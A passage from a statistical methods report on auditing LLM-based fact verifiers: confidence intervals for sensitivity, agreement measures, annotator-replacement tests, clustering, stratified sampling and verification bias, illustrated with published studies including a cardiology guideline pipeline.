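| Unsupported | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Supported | 5 | 90 | 95 |
| Total | 9 | 91 | 100 |

The verifier agrees with people on 94 of the 100 facts, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 98%. Its specificity is 90 out of 95, with a similar interval of 88% to 98%. But its sensitivity is estimated from five facts, of which it flagged four, and the interval is 28% to 99%. At the lower end, the verifier would miss 358 of the 500 unsupported facts in the full set, and at the upper end, two or three.

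The human labels also give an estimate of the hallucination rate that doesn't depend on the verifier. Five unsupported facts out of 100 put the rate between 1.6% and 11.3%.

These are exact intervals, also called Clopper–Pearson intervals. They contain every true value under which the observed count would be neither surprisingly high nor surprisingly low. To find the lower end for four out of five, one looks for the sensitivity s at which a verifier would flag four or more of five unsupported facts only 2.5% of the time. That probability is 5s⁴(1 − s) + s⁵, which equals 0.025 when s is 0.284. At the upper end, the verifier would flag four or fewer only 2.5% of the time, so 1 − s⁵ = 0.025 and s is 0.995. A spreadsheet can do the same calculation for any count k out of n: the lower end is BETA.INV(0.025, k, n − k + 1) and the upper end is BETA.INV(0.975, k + 1, n − k). (If k is 0 the lower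 end is 0, and if k equals n the upper end is 1.)

Many textbooks teach a simpler formula based on the normal distribution: the estimate plus or minus 1.96 × √(estimate × (1 − estimate) / n). It works for large samples, but when the verifier flags four facts out of five, it gives 80% plus or minus 35 points, or 45% to 115%. If the verifier had flagged all five, the formula would have given 100% plus or minus zero, although five facts are too few to show that a verifier never misses. A verifier with a true sensitivity of 80% flags all five in a third of such audits, so the formula's 95% interval contains the true sensitivity only 67% of the time.

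The exact interval, by contrast, is somewhat wider than it needs to be, because it contains the true value at least 95% of the time, and in this case more than 99%. The Wilson interval, a common compromise, runs from 38% to 96% here, which is still too wide to tell whether the verifier is any good at finding unsupported facts.

### Why sensitivity needs so many labels

In a random audit of this system, 95% of the labels go to supported facts. These labels help to measure specificity but not sensitivity. An auditor who wants 50 unsupported facts therefore has to label about 50 / 0.05 = 1,000 facts. The table shows the exact interval for sensitivity if the verifier flags 80% of the unsupported facts in each audit.

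| Random labels | Unsupported facts expected | Flagged | 95% interval for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 4 | 28% to 99% |
| 200 | 10 | 8 | 44% to 97% |
| 500 | 25 | 20 | 59% to 93% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 40 | 66% to 90% |
| 2,000 | 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |

Even 1,000 labels leave a range of more than 20 points. If two annotators each label all 1,000 facts at four minutes per label, the work takes about 133 hours in total. Auditors can use fewer labels by sampling flagged and accepted facts separately.

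The number of unsupported facts also varies from sample to sample. About one in eight random audits of 100 facts will contain two or fewer unsupported facts and so reveal almost nothing about sensitivity. To have a 90% chance of finding at least 50 unsupported facts, the auditor should plan to label about 1,200 facts rather than 1,000.

The less often a system hallucinates, the more facts an auditor must label to measure the verifier's sensitivity on it. At a hallucination rate of 20%, labeling 250 random facts yields 50 unsupported ones on average, but at a rate of 1% it takes 5,000. A fixed audit size, such as 100 facts, may therefore be adequate for a system that hallucinates a third of the time but nearly useless for one that rarely does.

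### Agreement, kappa and Youden's J

On these 100 facts, as on all 10,000, a program that accepts everything agrees with people more often than the example's verifier does. Other common measures give a very different impression:

| Measure | Example verifier | Program that accepts everything |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 94% | 95% |
| F1 for unsupported facts | 0.57 | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.54 | 0 |
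| Balanced accuracy | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Youden's J | 0.75 | 0 |

All the measures except raw agreement put the verifier first, but they differ in what else affects them.

Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance. People labelled 5% of the facts unsupported, and the verifier flagged 9%. If their judgements were independent, both would reject 0.05 × 0.09 = 0.45% of facts and both would accept 0.95 × 0.91 = 86.45%, so they would agree on 86.9% by chance. They actually agreed on 94%, which is 7.1 points above chance out of a possible 13.1, so kappa is 0.54. The program that accepts everything agrees with people on 95% of facts, but its expected agreement by chance is also 95%, so its kappa is 0.

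Kappa also depends on how often the system under test hallucinates. If h is the hallucination rate and f the flag rate, then

kappa = 2h(1 − h) × J / [h(1 − f) + f(1 − h)].

For a verifier with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, J is 0.75 at every hallucination rate, but kappa isn't:

| Hallucination rate | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.9% | 0.22 | 0.75 |
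| 5% | 94.3% | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 20% | 92.0% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 87.5% | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Kappa is low in the first row because, out of 10,000 facts, the verifier would correctly flag 80 and wrongly flag 495. Under a common rule of thumb, a kappa above 0.6 is "substantial" agreement. By that rule, the same verifier passes when it checks a poor extractor and fails when it checks a good one. Kappa is still useful for comparing two human annotators on the same facts, where neither set of labels is the standard for the other. But kappas from audits with different hallucination rates are not comparable.

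Collot, Fraser and colleagues (*Balanced Accuracy*, 2025) argue that developers should choose verifiers by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. It equals (J + 1) / 2, so it ranks verifiers in the same order as J, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. They want a measure that doesn't depend on how common the unsupported class is, stays the same when the class labels are swapped, and gives errors in both classes equal weight. F1 meets none of these criteria. It ignores correctly accepted facts, and it changes with the hallucination rate because flag precision does.

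Their main argument for J is that it is the slope of the flag-rate line, so a verifier with a higher J preserves more of the real difference between two systems, provided its error probabilities are the same for both.

They illustrate this with two judges that look for policy violations in 1,000 labelled responses, of which 83 are violations. The flag rates in the last row follow from their counts:

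| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 76% | 57% |
| Specificity | 85% | 92% |
| Raw agreement | 85% | 90% |
| Youden's J | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Flag rate (true rate 8.3%) | 19.6% | 11.6% |

Judge B scores higher on raw agreement and F1, but Collot and colleagues call judge A the correct choice because its J is higher. Judge B is still better for someone who publishes the flag rate without correcting it, because its rate is 3.3 points too high and judge A's is 11.3 points too high. J gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight, but specificity matters more here because violations are rare.

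Even for comparing systems, judge A's advantage is smaller than the difference in J suggests. A real difference between two systems appears 25% larger with judge A than with judge B, but judge A's results are also about 24% noisier because its flag rate is closer to 50%, where sampling variation is greater. Near a true rate of 8%, telling two systems apart would therefore take almost the same number of responses with either judge.

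Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Choosing by balanced accuracy found the judge that best ranked five models in 75% of cases, compared with 68% for raw agreement and 62% for F1. They drew each judge's sensitivity and its rate of wrong flags at random between 0 and 1, so half of the simulated judges were worse than guessing. Real candidates are usually much closer together, so the advantage of balanced accuracy may be smaller. The simulation still supports the general point that raw agreement is a poor guide when one class is rare, because its disadvantage was more than twice as large when the share of violations was 0.5% to 5% as when it was 30% to 70%.

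J is a good single number for rating a verifier, but it carries the uncertainty in both sensitivity and specificity. In the audit of 100 facts, even if the specificity estimate were exactly right, the interval for sensitivity would allow any J between 0.23 and 0.94. Readers can calculate every measure in this comparison, along with the intervals, if a paper reports the four counts.

### Testing whether a verifier can replace an annotator

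An agreement figure is hard to interpret without knowing how well people do on the same task. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test of whether a model is at least as good a choice as another human annotator. Applied to extracted facts, it works as follows:

1. At least three people label the same random facts, usually 50 to 100 of them. The verifier labels them too.
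2. The tester sets one annotator aside. For each fact, the verifier's score is the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label as the verifier. The annotator who was set aside gets a score in the same way.
3. The tester counts the share of facts on which the verifier scores at least as high as this annotator, and the share on which the annotator scores at least as high as the verifier. Ties count towards both shares.
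4. A t-test shows whether the verifier's share is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus an allowance, which reflects the lower cost of the verifier. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 if the annotators are experts, 0.15 if they are trained workers and 0.1 if they are crowd workers.
5. The tester repeats steps 2 to 4 for every annotator and corrects for having run several tests. The verifier passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

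Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six models, and the results depended heavily on the task. Without worked examples in the prompt, no model passed on two of the datasets, but almost every model passed on four others.

The allowance is a problem when unsupported facts are rare. Suppose three annotators label the 100 facts in the example audit without a mistake. The program that accepts everything ties with each annotator on the 95 supported facts and loses on the 5 unsupported ones, so its share is 95% and the annotator's is 100%. With this gap of 5 points, the program easily passes at an allowance of 20 points and still passes at 10. The example's verifier catches four of the five unsupported facts but also raises five false alarms, so it loses on six facts and narrowly fails at an allowance of 10.

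Something similar happened in one of the ten datasets, SummEval, a set of expert ratings of machine-written summaries. For consistency (whether the summary agrees with its source), 89% of the expert ratings were the top score. Mistral-v3, a small open-weight model, passed the test on consistency and was the only model whose ratings were similarly skewed towards the top. Yet across all the aspects the experts rated, its scores correlated with theirs at only 0.12. Calderon and colleagues see it as a strength of the test that it detects the match between the two distributions. That may be reasonable for replacing an annotator, but a model can match the distribution without being able to find the inconsistent summaries. The researchers also describe a version of the test that gives more weight to rare labels, and anyone who applies the test where hallucinations are rare should use that version.

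A verifier that is as accurate as a person can still produce a biased rate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 facts are unsupported. An annotator who misses 15 of them and wrongly flags 15 supported facts makes 30 mistakes but still gets the correct rate of 5%. A verifier that misses none and wrongly flags 30 supported facts also makes 30 mistakes, but its rate is 8%. If the other annotators label everything correctly, the test cannot distinguish the two. Checking 10,000 facts instead of 1,000 makes the verifier's rate more precise, but it stays about 3 points too high.

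*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) is a later version that doesn't require the same people to label every item. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items with three human labels each, replaces one of the three with the model's label, and compares agreement before and after the replacement. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does but works for more than two annotators. The model passes if replacing a person increases disagreement by no more than 10%, after allowing for sampling error.

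Because this version corrects for chance, it is much harder to pass by accepting everything. Three perfect annotators never disagree, so alpha is 1 before the replacement and cannot increase. It falls to 0.48 with the program that accepts everything and to 0.66 with the example's verifier. Both therefore fail, but the useful verifier scores higher.

Omar and colleagues ran the test on 20 datasets, and 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed. About 100 items were often sufficient, although tasks with only two labels needed more. On one dataset that also had known correct answers, 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

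This is good evidence that the test identifies accurate annotators, but not that their errors cancel out in a rate. Omar and colleagues used simulations to set the 10% margin. In the basic version, an annotator who errs picks a label according to how common each label is overall. Such errors leave the expected share of each label unchanged, so no simulated annotator can bias the rate. Later simulations included biased annotators, but measured whether the more accurate ones passed, not whether the resulting rates were correct. Omar and colleagues also point out that the test cannot detect errors the model shares with the human annotators.

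Passing either test is a reason to use a verifier in place of an additional annotator. An auditor still needs the verifier's sensitivity and specificity to find out how far its flag rate is from the hallucination rate.

### Facts from the same document

The exact interval assumes that the audited facts are independent, but facts from the same document often aren't. If a company filing reports amounts in thousands of dollars and the verifier misses the note stating the unit, it may wrongly flag every amount in the filing. If the retrieval program can't handle a badly scanned contract, most facts from that contract may fail for the same reason. Labelling ten facts from such a document provides little more information than labelling two or three.

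Survey statisticians describe the loss with a number called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r.

Here m is the number of audited facts per document, and r is the correlation between the verifier's errors on two facts from the same document. Dividing the number of audited facts by the design effect gives the number of independent facts that would be equally informative. If an audit draws 100 facts, ten from each of ten documents, a correlation of 0.1 gives a design effect of 1.9, so the audit is as informative as about 53 independent facts. With a correlation of 0.3, that number falls to about 27.

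The audit of *HALLUHARD* by Fan and colleagues covered about 120 claims from ten responses, or about twelve per response. If the claims were independent, the margin of error around the 87.9% agreement on content would be about 6 points either way. If claims from the same response had a correlation of 0.1, it would be about 8. Nobody knows the actual correlation, and ten responses are too few to estimate it well.

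Drawing individual facts from the whole list avoids most of this problem. Suppose the 10,000 facts in the example come from 500 documents with 20 facts each. A random sample of 100 facts will then come from about 91 documents. But annotators will have to open those 91 documents instead of ten, which hardly matters for short news items but does for 200-page filings.

When documents are long, picking 35 at random and labeling three facts from each may be more practical. With a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is only 1.2. If some documents contain many more facts than others, the auditor should weight each audited fact by the number of facts in its document. Otherwise a filing with ten facts will influence the result as much as one with two hundred.

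The auditor can get an interval from such a sample by resampling whole documents, which means drawing 35 documents from the 35 in the audit, with repeats allowed, and recalculating sensitivity and specificity. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The method is unreliable with only a handful of documents, or when the verifier made no errors in one of the classes. If the verifier flagged every unsupported fact in the audit, every resample will give a sensitivity of 100%. In that case it is safer to divide the number of unsupported facts and the number flagged by the design effect, and use the results in the exact interval formula.

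Both replacement tests treat the items as independent, so a tester who applies them to several facts per document will get results that look more certain than they are.

### Facts used for tuning cannot serve as the audit

Developers usually also need labelled facts before the audit, to find a good instruction for the verifier. The instruction's wording can change the verdicts drastically, as Fox and colleagues found with AI scribes. Trying several instructions on the same 100 labelled facts and reporting the agreement of the best one tends to overstate how well it will agree with labels on new facts.

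That figure will be too high. Suppose a developer tries 20 instructions that all have a true agreement of 94%. On any 100 facts, some will do better than 94% and some worse by chance. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will agree with people on about 98 of the 100 facts on average. On new facts, its agreement will average 94%. In practice, different instructions for the same model tend to fail on the same facts, so the inflation is usually smaller, but it is hard to tell by how much.

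The effect is worse for sensitivity because the estimate depends on so few facts. If each of the 20 instructions has a true sensitivity of 80%, each has a one-in-three chance of flagging all five unsupported facts in the sample. Under the same assumption of independence, at least one almost certainly will. The developer could then report a sensitivity of 100% for a verifier that misses a fifth of unsupported facts.

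Omar and colleagues' results may include some of this inflation. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations with the default prompt, which asks for step-by-step reasoning. They passed in 95 when each model could use whichever of up to five prompting methods worked best, though no single method produced more than 83 passes. Some of the increase probably reflects real differences in which prompt suits which task, but trying several prompts also gives a model more chances to pass by luck.

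Besides choosing an instruction, a developer can tune a verifier by putting labelled facts into the prompt as examples, or by rewriting the rule for rounded numbers after reading the verifier's mistakes. Both fit the verifier to those facts. If the verifier returns a score from 0 to 1, choosing the threshold above which it flags a fact also fits it to the facts used to make that choice. Collot and colleagues recommend the threshold that maximises J, and note that finding it requires labelled data in addition to the set used to measure the judge.

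All the facts from a document should go in either the tuning set or the audit set. If a developer has adjusted the instruction to handle the units in one filing, auditing on other facts from that filing will make the verifier look better than it is. Jiang and colleagues took this precaution with their detector of faulty reasoning, keeping all ten generated attempts at each problem together in either the calibration data or the evaluation data. Contracts or filings that share a template may also need to be kept together.

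The audit should come after the developers have settled on the model, the instruction, the retrieval settings and any threshold. If they then change the instruction because of the audit's results, the audited facts have become tuning data, and they need a fresh random sample to audit the new version of the verifier.

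## Auditing flagged and accepted facts separately

Before an audit begins, the verifier has divided the facts into flagged and accepted groups, and the auditor knows the size of each. Simple random sampling doesn't use this information. In the example with 10,000 facts, 8.75% are flagged, but a random sample of 200 will include anywhere from about 10 to 25 flagged facts. Stratified sampling is more efficient because the auditor decides in advance how many facts to label from each group, picks them at random within the group, and weights the two results by group size.

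### Weighting the two groups

The verifier has either flagged or accepted each unsupported fact, so the hallucination rate is the sum of two parts:

h = flag rate × flag precision + (1 − flag rate) × miss rate among accepted facts.

The verdicts give the flag rate, and the audit gives the other two rates. Suppose people label 100 flagged and 100 accepted facts, and find that 46 of the flagged facts and one of the accepted facts are unsupported. The estimate is 0.0875 × 0.46 + 0.9125 × 0.01 = 4.9%, close to the true 5%. Pooling the labels without weights would give 47 out of 200, or 23.5%, because half of the labels come from the flagged group, which holds less than a tenth of the facts.

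The formula works even if the verifier is bad. If its verdicts were random, both groups would contain the same share of unsupported facts, and the weighted result would still be right on average, though no more precise than a random sample. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, make the same point about grouping a model's answers by how confident the model claims to be. Even if the confidence scores are badly wrong, the estimate is right on average as long as people check a random sample from each group and weight the groups by size.

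The usual measure of precision is the standard error, which is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value over repeated samples. Write f for the flag rate, p for flag precision and m for the miss rate among accepted facts. With a labels on flagged facts and b labels on accepted ones,

standard error = √[f² × p(1 − p) / a + (1 − f)² × m(1 − m) / b].

For 200 labels in the example, this gives:

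| Flagged facts labelled | Accepted facts labelled | Standard error of h, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 180 | 1.20 |
| 40 | 160 | 1.02 |
| 63 | 137 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.05 |
| 140 | 60 | 1.28 |
| 180 | 20 | 2.15 |

If people label 200 facts drawn at random from the whole list and count the unsupported ones, the standard error is 1.54 points. An auditor would need about 495 random labels to match the precision of the best split in the table, which puts 31% of the labels on flagged facts. The equal split is as precise as about 435 random labels. But putting 180 of the 200 labels on flagged facts gives a less precise rate than sampling at random.

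These standard errors are useful for planning but less reliable for reporting the result, because the sample may contain only one or two missed facts. Exact intervals are safer in that case.

### Why accepted facts need most of the labels

With 100 labels in each group, each label on an accepted fact represents 91 facts, and each label on a flagged fact represents fewer than nine. Finding one more unsupported fact in the accepted sample therefore raises the estimated hallucination rate by 0.9 percentage points, compared with 0.09 in the flagged sample.

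However, about 99% of accepted facts are supported, compared with about half of flagged facts, so labels vary much less among the accepted facts. The best split, known as Neyman allocation, gives each group labels in proportion to its share of the facts times the standard deviation of its labels. This product is 0.0875 × √(0.457 × 0.543) = 0.044 for the flagged facts and 0.9125 × √(0.011 × 0.989) = 0.095 for the accepted facts, so the accepted facts should get a little over two labels for every one given to the flagged facts.

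In this example, the accepted facts should get more than half of the labels whenever the miss rate is above about 0.23%, and few auditors could be confident beforehand that their verifier's miss rate is lower than that. The best split changes if the verifier flags most facts, because the flagged group is then large and contains a mix of correct and incorrect facts.

Using a small pilot to choose the split can go badly wrong. A pilot of 30 accepted facts will contain no missed facts about 72% of the time. The estimated standard deviation for accepted facts is then zero, and the formula assigns all the remaining labels to flagged facts. It is better to plan with a cautious guess, such as a miss rate of 2%, or to put a third of the labels on flagged facts and two thirds on accepted ones. A rough guess is good enough because the standard error barely changes near the best split.

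Using more groups can also help, but dividing the labels equally among them is risky. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5 on 8,000 exam questions with known answers, which the model got right 80.5% of the time. They grouped the answers by the model's stated confidence. With 200 labels, the typical error of the estimated accuracy was 4.56 points with equal numbers of labels per group, 2.46 with labels proportional to group size, and 2.41 with Neyman allocation. A plain random sample would have had a standard error of about 2.8 points, so the equal split was worse than not grouping at all, because it put too many labels in small groups that hardly affect the total. The equal split works well in the verifier example because there are only two groups, and the small one is much more mixed than the large one.

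### What a partial audit measures

Many auditors check only the flagged facts, since there are few of them and someone may need to read them anyway. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how often language models confidently give wrong answers before and after the training that turns them into assistants. A string-matching program, not a language model, compared each answer with a list of accepted names. Two annotators checked a random sample of 500 answers that the program had scored as wrong and the model had given with at least 95% confidence. They confirmed that 493 (98.6%) were wrong, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.942. The other seven mostly involved details, such as a nickname missing from the list.

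This estimate of flag precision is precise, but it doesn't measure how many wrong answers the program missed, because nobody checked the answers it scored as correct. A program that looks for a name can easily accept a wrong statement that contains that name.

The gap hardly affects the study's main conclusion. On 22,267 questions, one model, Mistral-7B, gave 97 confident wrong answers before this training and 1,366 afterwards, a 14-fold increase. Even if one in twenty of the confident answers scored as correct was wrong, the increase would still be about sevenfold. But measuring the error rate itself, rather than detecting a large difference between two versions of a model, would require auditing the accepted answers as well.

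A model whose flags are almost all correct can still miss many of the cases it should have flagged. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) used a small language model to sort 35,618 LinkedIn job postings into remote and non-remote jobs. Only about 300 of the postings it flagged as remote disagreed with the employers' own entries, and 86% of those were remote according to their text. Yet the model missed about 2,600 remote postings, 55% of all remote postings, so counting its flags would understate the number of remote jobs by roughly half.

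The model caught jobs described as remote at the top of a short posting but missed those that mentioned it once in a long one. If a verifier has a similar weakness, an auditor can divide the accepted facts by document length and label more of those from long documents, again using weights. Farahat also divided the unflagged postings into groups, but by how likely the model was to flag similar postings. Even so, a single label in the largest group could represent 300 postings, and that group accounted for most of the uncertainty.

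Farahat also found signs that people label differently when they can see information related to the result. When a reader could see the salaries, their classifications of remote jobs tracked pay about three times as steeply as when the salaries were hidden, although the difference was not conclusive. An auditor of a verifier should therefore hide the verdicts and shuffle the flagged and accepted facts into one list, because annotators who receive the flagged facts as a separate batch can guess what the verifier decided.

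Some audits cover both groups but report a result that applies only to the audit's own mix of the two. In *HIVE*, Zhao, Yu and Zhao (2026) trained a hallucination detector for diffusion language models, which produce a text by refining it over many steps. A language model labelled short answers for the training data as correct or incorrect by comparing them with reference answers, and a program then corrected some of the labels. The researchers checked these labels on 120 answers, with ten labelled correct and ten labelled incorrect for each of six combinations of model and question set. Two annotators judged the answers without seeing the labels, then settled their disagreements. The automatic labels matched the final human ones on 92.5% of the answers.

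In the full data, however, between 61% and 83% of the answers were labelled incorrect, depending on the combination, compared with 50% in the sample. Zhao and colleagues note that the 92.5% describes only the balanced sample. The figure for the full data depends on which labels were wrong. They also report an average F1 score of 92.46 across the two classes, which is possible only if all nine mistakes had the same label, so either 15% of the "incorrect" labels were wrong and none of the "correct" ones, or the reverse.

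For the combination with the lowest share of "incorrect" labels, 61.4%, the true share would be about 52% if the mistakes were among those labels and about 67% if they were among the "correct" ones. These estimates assume the same error rates in every combination and ignore sampling error. If Zhao and colleagues had published the results for the two groups of 60 separately, readers could have weighted them and known which case applied.

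### Verification bias in medical testing

Doctors face the same problem when they evaluate a diagnostic test. Patients with an abnormal scan usually get a biopsy, which settles whether they have the disease, while most patients with a normal scan don't. If researchers calculate sensitivity and specificity only from the patients who had a biopsy, both estimates are biased. This is called verification bias, and Begg and Greenes published a standard correction for it in 1983.

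Researchers often failed to notice verification bias. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, one review found that they had missed it in 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980. Another found the bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients. Of 100 patients with an abnormal scan, 75 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 50. Of 400 with a normal scan, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds disease in five. Among the patients with a biopsy, sensitivity is 50 / 55 = 91% and specificity is 35 / 60 = 58%. The correction scales the biopsy results in each group up to the group's full size, giving about 67 patients with disease among the abnormal scans and 50 among the normal ones. Sensitivity then falls to 67 / 117 = 57%,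 and specificity rises to 91%.

An audit with equal numbers of flagged and accepted facts distorts the verifier's sensitivity and specificity in the same way. In the audit that found 46 unsupported facts among those flagged and one among those accepted, the raw counts give a sensitivity of 46 / 47 = 98% and a specificity of 99 / 153 = 65%. After weighting, sensitivity is 82% and specificity is 95%, close to the true values of 80% and 95%.

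The correction assumes that, among patients with the same test result, those who had a biopsy are as likely to be ill as those who didn't. In medicine this is often doubtful, since a doctor may order a biopsy because of other symptoms. An auditor can make sure the assumption holds by picking at random from the flagged facts and from the accepted facts.

Even with random selection, a few missed cases can greatly change the corrected sensitivity. In the example from Cronin and Vickers, it is 57% with five missed cases among the 40 biopsies, but 77% with two, 87% with one and 100% with none. They also describe a study of a cervical cancer test with 435 participants, which found no missed cases and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. A single missed case would have lowered that to 70%.

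An audit of 100 flagged and 100 accepted facts is just as fragile. The table assumes that 46 of the flagged facts are unsupported:

| Missed facts found among 100 accepted | Estimated hallucination rate | Estimated sensitivity | Chance of this result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 100% | 33% |
| 1 | 4.9% | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 69% | 20% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 60% | 7% |

A third of such audits would find no missed facts, so the verifier would appear to catch everything. The estimate's stability depends on the number of misses people find, not the total number of labels. Cronin and Vickers also examined a study of a heart scan with 32 missed cases. Changing that number to 25 or 40 moved the corrected sensitivity only from 65% to 68% or 62%. To find 32 missed facts in the running example, people would have to label about 2,900 accepted facts.

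Sampling flagged and accepted facts separately saves many labels when estimating the hallucination rate, but almost none when estimating sensitivity. With 200 labels on randomly sampled facts, the standard error of the sensitivity estimate is about 13 percentage points. Putting about 10% of the labels on flagged facts, the best split for sensitivity, lowers it only to 12, and an equal split raises it to about 15.

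### A cardiology study that checked both groups

Masimov and colleagues audited both the flagged and the accepted claims of their cardiology pipeline, and tracked what happened when the pipeline acted on its verdicts. They prepared 160 questions on four guidelines, 100 of them about patients from published case reports. GPT-5.4 answered each question from memory in six or seven sentences. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, split the answer into claims, and a retrieval program fetched the five guideline passages most similar to each general claim. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether the passages supported the claim, refuted it or did neither. If it judged any claims refuted, GPT-5.4 rewrote the answer to fix them, in up to three rounds.

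Masimov and colleagues ran every question through four versions of the retrieval step, three times each, for a total of 1,920 runs. Within a run, all four versions checked the same answer, so one claim could be flagged up to four times. The 606 flags came from only 160 distinct claims. The audit sorted them into four classes:

- 284 were true hallucinations, which contradict the guidelines.
- 235 were verifier errors, where the claim agrees with the guidelines.
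- 50 were cross-source deviations, where another source supports the claim and nothing in the guidelines directly contradicts it.
- 37 were version mismatches, where the claim follows a different version of the guideline.

The verifier was more reliable when it reached the same verdict with different evidence. Of the distinct claims it flagged under all four versions of retrieval, 56% were true hallucinations, compared with 26% of those it flagged under only one.

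They first drew 300 claims that the verifier had accepted as supported and gave them, with the same passages, to a second judge, GPT-5.4, which disputed 11. The physician reviewed these 11 and a random 89 of the other 289, for 100 in total. Three of the 11 disputed claims were wrong, as were two of the 89 undisputed ones. Weighting these shares by 11/300 and 289/300 gives the miss rate of 3.2%. In their discussion, Masimov and colleagues also cite the review as confirming that 95% of accepted claims are correct, but that figure is unweighted, and the weighted one is about 97%.

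The disputed claims were twelve times as likely to be wrong, so a physician looking for errors should start with them. But there were so few of them that both models had accepted about two thirds of the estimated misses, and an audit of the disputed claims alone would leave out most of the errors.

#### Combining the two groups

Masimov and colleagues don't combine the results for flagged and accepted claims, so this report does so here. Adding the 284 hallucinations among the flagged claims to the estimated 452 among the 14,274 accepted ones gives 736 out of 14,880, a hallucination rate of 4.9%. The flag rate is 4.1% (606 out of 14,880).

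Correcting the 4.1% flag rate for wrong flags alone would lower it to 1.9%, but including the misses raises the estimate to slightly above 4.1%. Given the interval for the miss rate, the combined estimate ranges from 2.5% to 8.4%, so the true rate may still be below 4.1%.

The two counts can be added because both count individual appearances of a claim in the first check, across the same 1,920 runs. But the physician's sample came only from claims the verifier had judged supported, so the 3.2% may not apply to all of the 14,274 if they also include claims it found unverifiable. Because some claims are repeated, the audit also contains less independent information than the totals suggest.

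The two reviews also used different standards. The audit compared flagged claims with the guidelines, while the physician judged whether accepted claims were clinically correct. Medical researchers call this differential verification. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high. The direction of the error in the cardiology study is unknown because it isn't clear which standard is better. All five errors the physician found were also departures from the guidelines, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170, so the standards may have been close in practice. If the 87 cross-source and version cases counted as hallucinations, the combined rate would be 5.5%.

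Since the audit covered every flag, all the sampling error comes from the 100 accepted claims, and it is about 1.5 points on the combined rate. If the rate had been the only goal, splitting the same 706 reviews into about 76 flagged and 630 accepted claims would have roughly halved the standard error, assuming the claims are independent. Masimov and colleagues examined every flag because they also wanted to know what kinds of mistakes the verifier made and what the rewriting did to each claim.

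#### The second judge and the repeated runs

The second judge also reviewed all 606 flagged claims. Across these and the 300 accepted claims, it agreed with the verifier 74.2% of the time (kappa 0.505). Like the 92.5% for HIVE, this figure reflects the audit's mix, in which two thirds of the claims were flagged. The judge agreed with 63% of the flags and 96% of the acceptances, so at the natural flag rate of 4.1%, the two models would agree on about 95% of claims. Kappa would barely change, at 0.48.

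Using this judge as a second check would remove only some of the verifier's mistakes. It confirmed 234 of the 284 true hallucinations, but it also refuted 113 of the 235 claims that the verifier had flagged in error. The judge was the same model that wrote the answers.

Repeating the check changed the verdicts considerably. The audit found 59 distinct true hallucinations. With any one version of retrieval, a single run flagged on average 36% to 41% of them, while three runs together flagged 71% to 80%. Some of this variation may come from the answers rather than the verifier, because each run seems to have started with a new answer, which may not have contained the same mistake. Extra runs also add wrong flags. Over all runs and versions, 59 of the 160 distinct flagged claims (37%) were true hallucinations, compared with 47% of the individual flags.

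Masimov and colleagues call these percentages recall, but the percentages don't measure sensitivity. The 59 hallucinations include only errors that the verifier flagged at least once, not those it accepted every time. An estimate from the combined counts includes both and puts sensitivity at 39% (284 / 736). The interval for the miss rate is consistent with a sensitivity anywhere from 23% to 75%.

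#### Harm from acting on wrong flags

The rewriting cleanly corrected 38 of the 59 distinct hallucinations. However, the verifier had also wrongly flagged 75 distinct claims that agreed with the guidelines, and GPT-5.4 made 15 of these wrong by following the verifier's objections. It weakened other correct claims until the verifier stopped flagging them.

After the last round, the verifier still refuted 76 claims in the final answers. Of these, 49 were real errors and 27 were correct claims. The rewriting had introduced 17 of the 49 errors.

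Masimov and colleagues report that only 32 of the 1,920 final answers, or 1.7%, contained a genuine error, and conclude that the pipeline reduced hallucinated content about tenfold. Their count includes only claims that the verifier still refuted at the end, so it omits wrong claims that the verifier had accepted and therefore not flagged for correction. If the estimated 452 accepted errors stayed in the answers, about one for every four answers, the total fell from 736 errors to about 500, a reduction of about a third.

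## Testing whether the verifier accepts or rejects too readily

A lenient verifier accepts facts it should flag, which lowers its sensitivity, while a severe one flags facts it should accept, which lowers its specificity. A verifier can have both faults, as in the example with 10,000 facts, where it wrongly accepts 100 facts and wrongly flags 475.

The flag rate alone can't separate the two. Suppose a developer finds the example's flag rate of 8.75% suspiciously high and tells the verifier to flag only clear cases. If it then flags 250 of the 500 unsupported facts and 250 of the 9,500 supported ones, the flag rate equals the true hallucination rate of 5%. But the verifier now misses half of the unsupported facts, and its flag rate will again differ from the true rate on a system that hallucinates more or less often.

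### Leniency in judges of code feedback

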